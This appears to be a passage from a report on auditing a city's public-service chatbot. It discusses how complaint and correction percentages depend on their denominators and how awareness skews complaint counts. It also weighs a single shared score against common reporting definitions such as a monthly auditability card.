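A percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. The city's six corrections are 10% of all complaints and 25% of the valid ones, but only 1.2% of the roughly 500 wrong answers estimated from the clerks' review. Adding the ten answers that clerks changed brings the total to 16, or about 3% of the errors. All four percentages are correct, but the last comes closest to a resident's chance of getting a wrong answer corrected. It is also the least certain, because the estimate of 500 comes from a small test. The city should publish it with that warning, since the more certain 10% covers only people who complained.

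A low complaint rate is especially easy to misread, because it also depends on whether residents notice mistakes and know how to complain. Suppose that 40% of people with a wrong answer notice, 30% of those know how to complain, and 40% of those do so. With 500 wrong answers, the number of valid complaints is

500 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 24

If the city moved the complaints form to a page that few people visit, and only 10% of those who noticed a mistake knew how to complain, the number of complaints would fall to eight. The chatbot would appear three times as reliable while making as many errors as before. To find out whether complaints fell because there were fewer errors or because fewer people knew how to complain, the city could contact a random sample of residents whom the chatbot had refused, check whether the refusals were right, and ask whether they knew where to complain. A fall in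 complaints indicates improvement only if awareness has stayed the same and independent checks also find fewer errors.

### Should everyone use the same score?

A city choosing between three chatbots may receive three sets of figures, each showing what the supplier does best. A shared score would let the city compare the chatbots and would stop suppliers from picking the measure on which they look best. It could also show change over time and help small cities that have no experts of their own. Chaturvedi and colleagues count the lack of shared metrics among the field's main gaps, because without them researchers cannot compare how well different mechanisms work across studies.

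Public scores can also attract attention and prompt disclosure. For example, companies wrote reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, mention an index that ranks countries on progress towards responsible AI. They consider such rankings useful for policy and public awareness but say practitioners need finer measures.

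The main objection to a single score is that somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide the result. If the city gives half the weight to logging and divides the rest equally among the other five results in the chatbot's table, the chatbot scores about 78%. If the city gives half the weight to corrections instead, the score is about 42%. The two sets of weights reflect different views of whom the chatbot should answer to, and a reader who sees only the total cannot tell which view the city took.

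A common score also requires a measure that works equally well everywhere, and Wallach and colleagues warn that a measure shown to be valid in one setting may not be valid in another. Reconstructing an answer matters much more when someone may appeal against it than when a chatbot gives a library's opening hours. A system with a perfect score could still leave an important complaint unanswered. Chaturvedi and colleagues concede that their own framework could fail when every record and procedure is in place but people object to the decision rule itself.

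Most of the benefits of a shared score come from common definitions, which do not require a single total. If two suppliers both report the share of all their answers that an outsider can reconstruct, a buyer can compare them on that measure, whatever weight the buyer gives it. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" for AI agents, a short standard report based on the model card. A city could publish a similar card each month, listing the numerator, denominator and minimum for each measure, and the name of the official who set the minimum. The share of wrong answers that were corrected should be at the top. Some readers would still average the measures, but they would have to choose the weights themselves.
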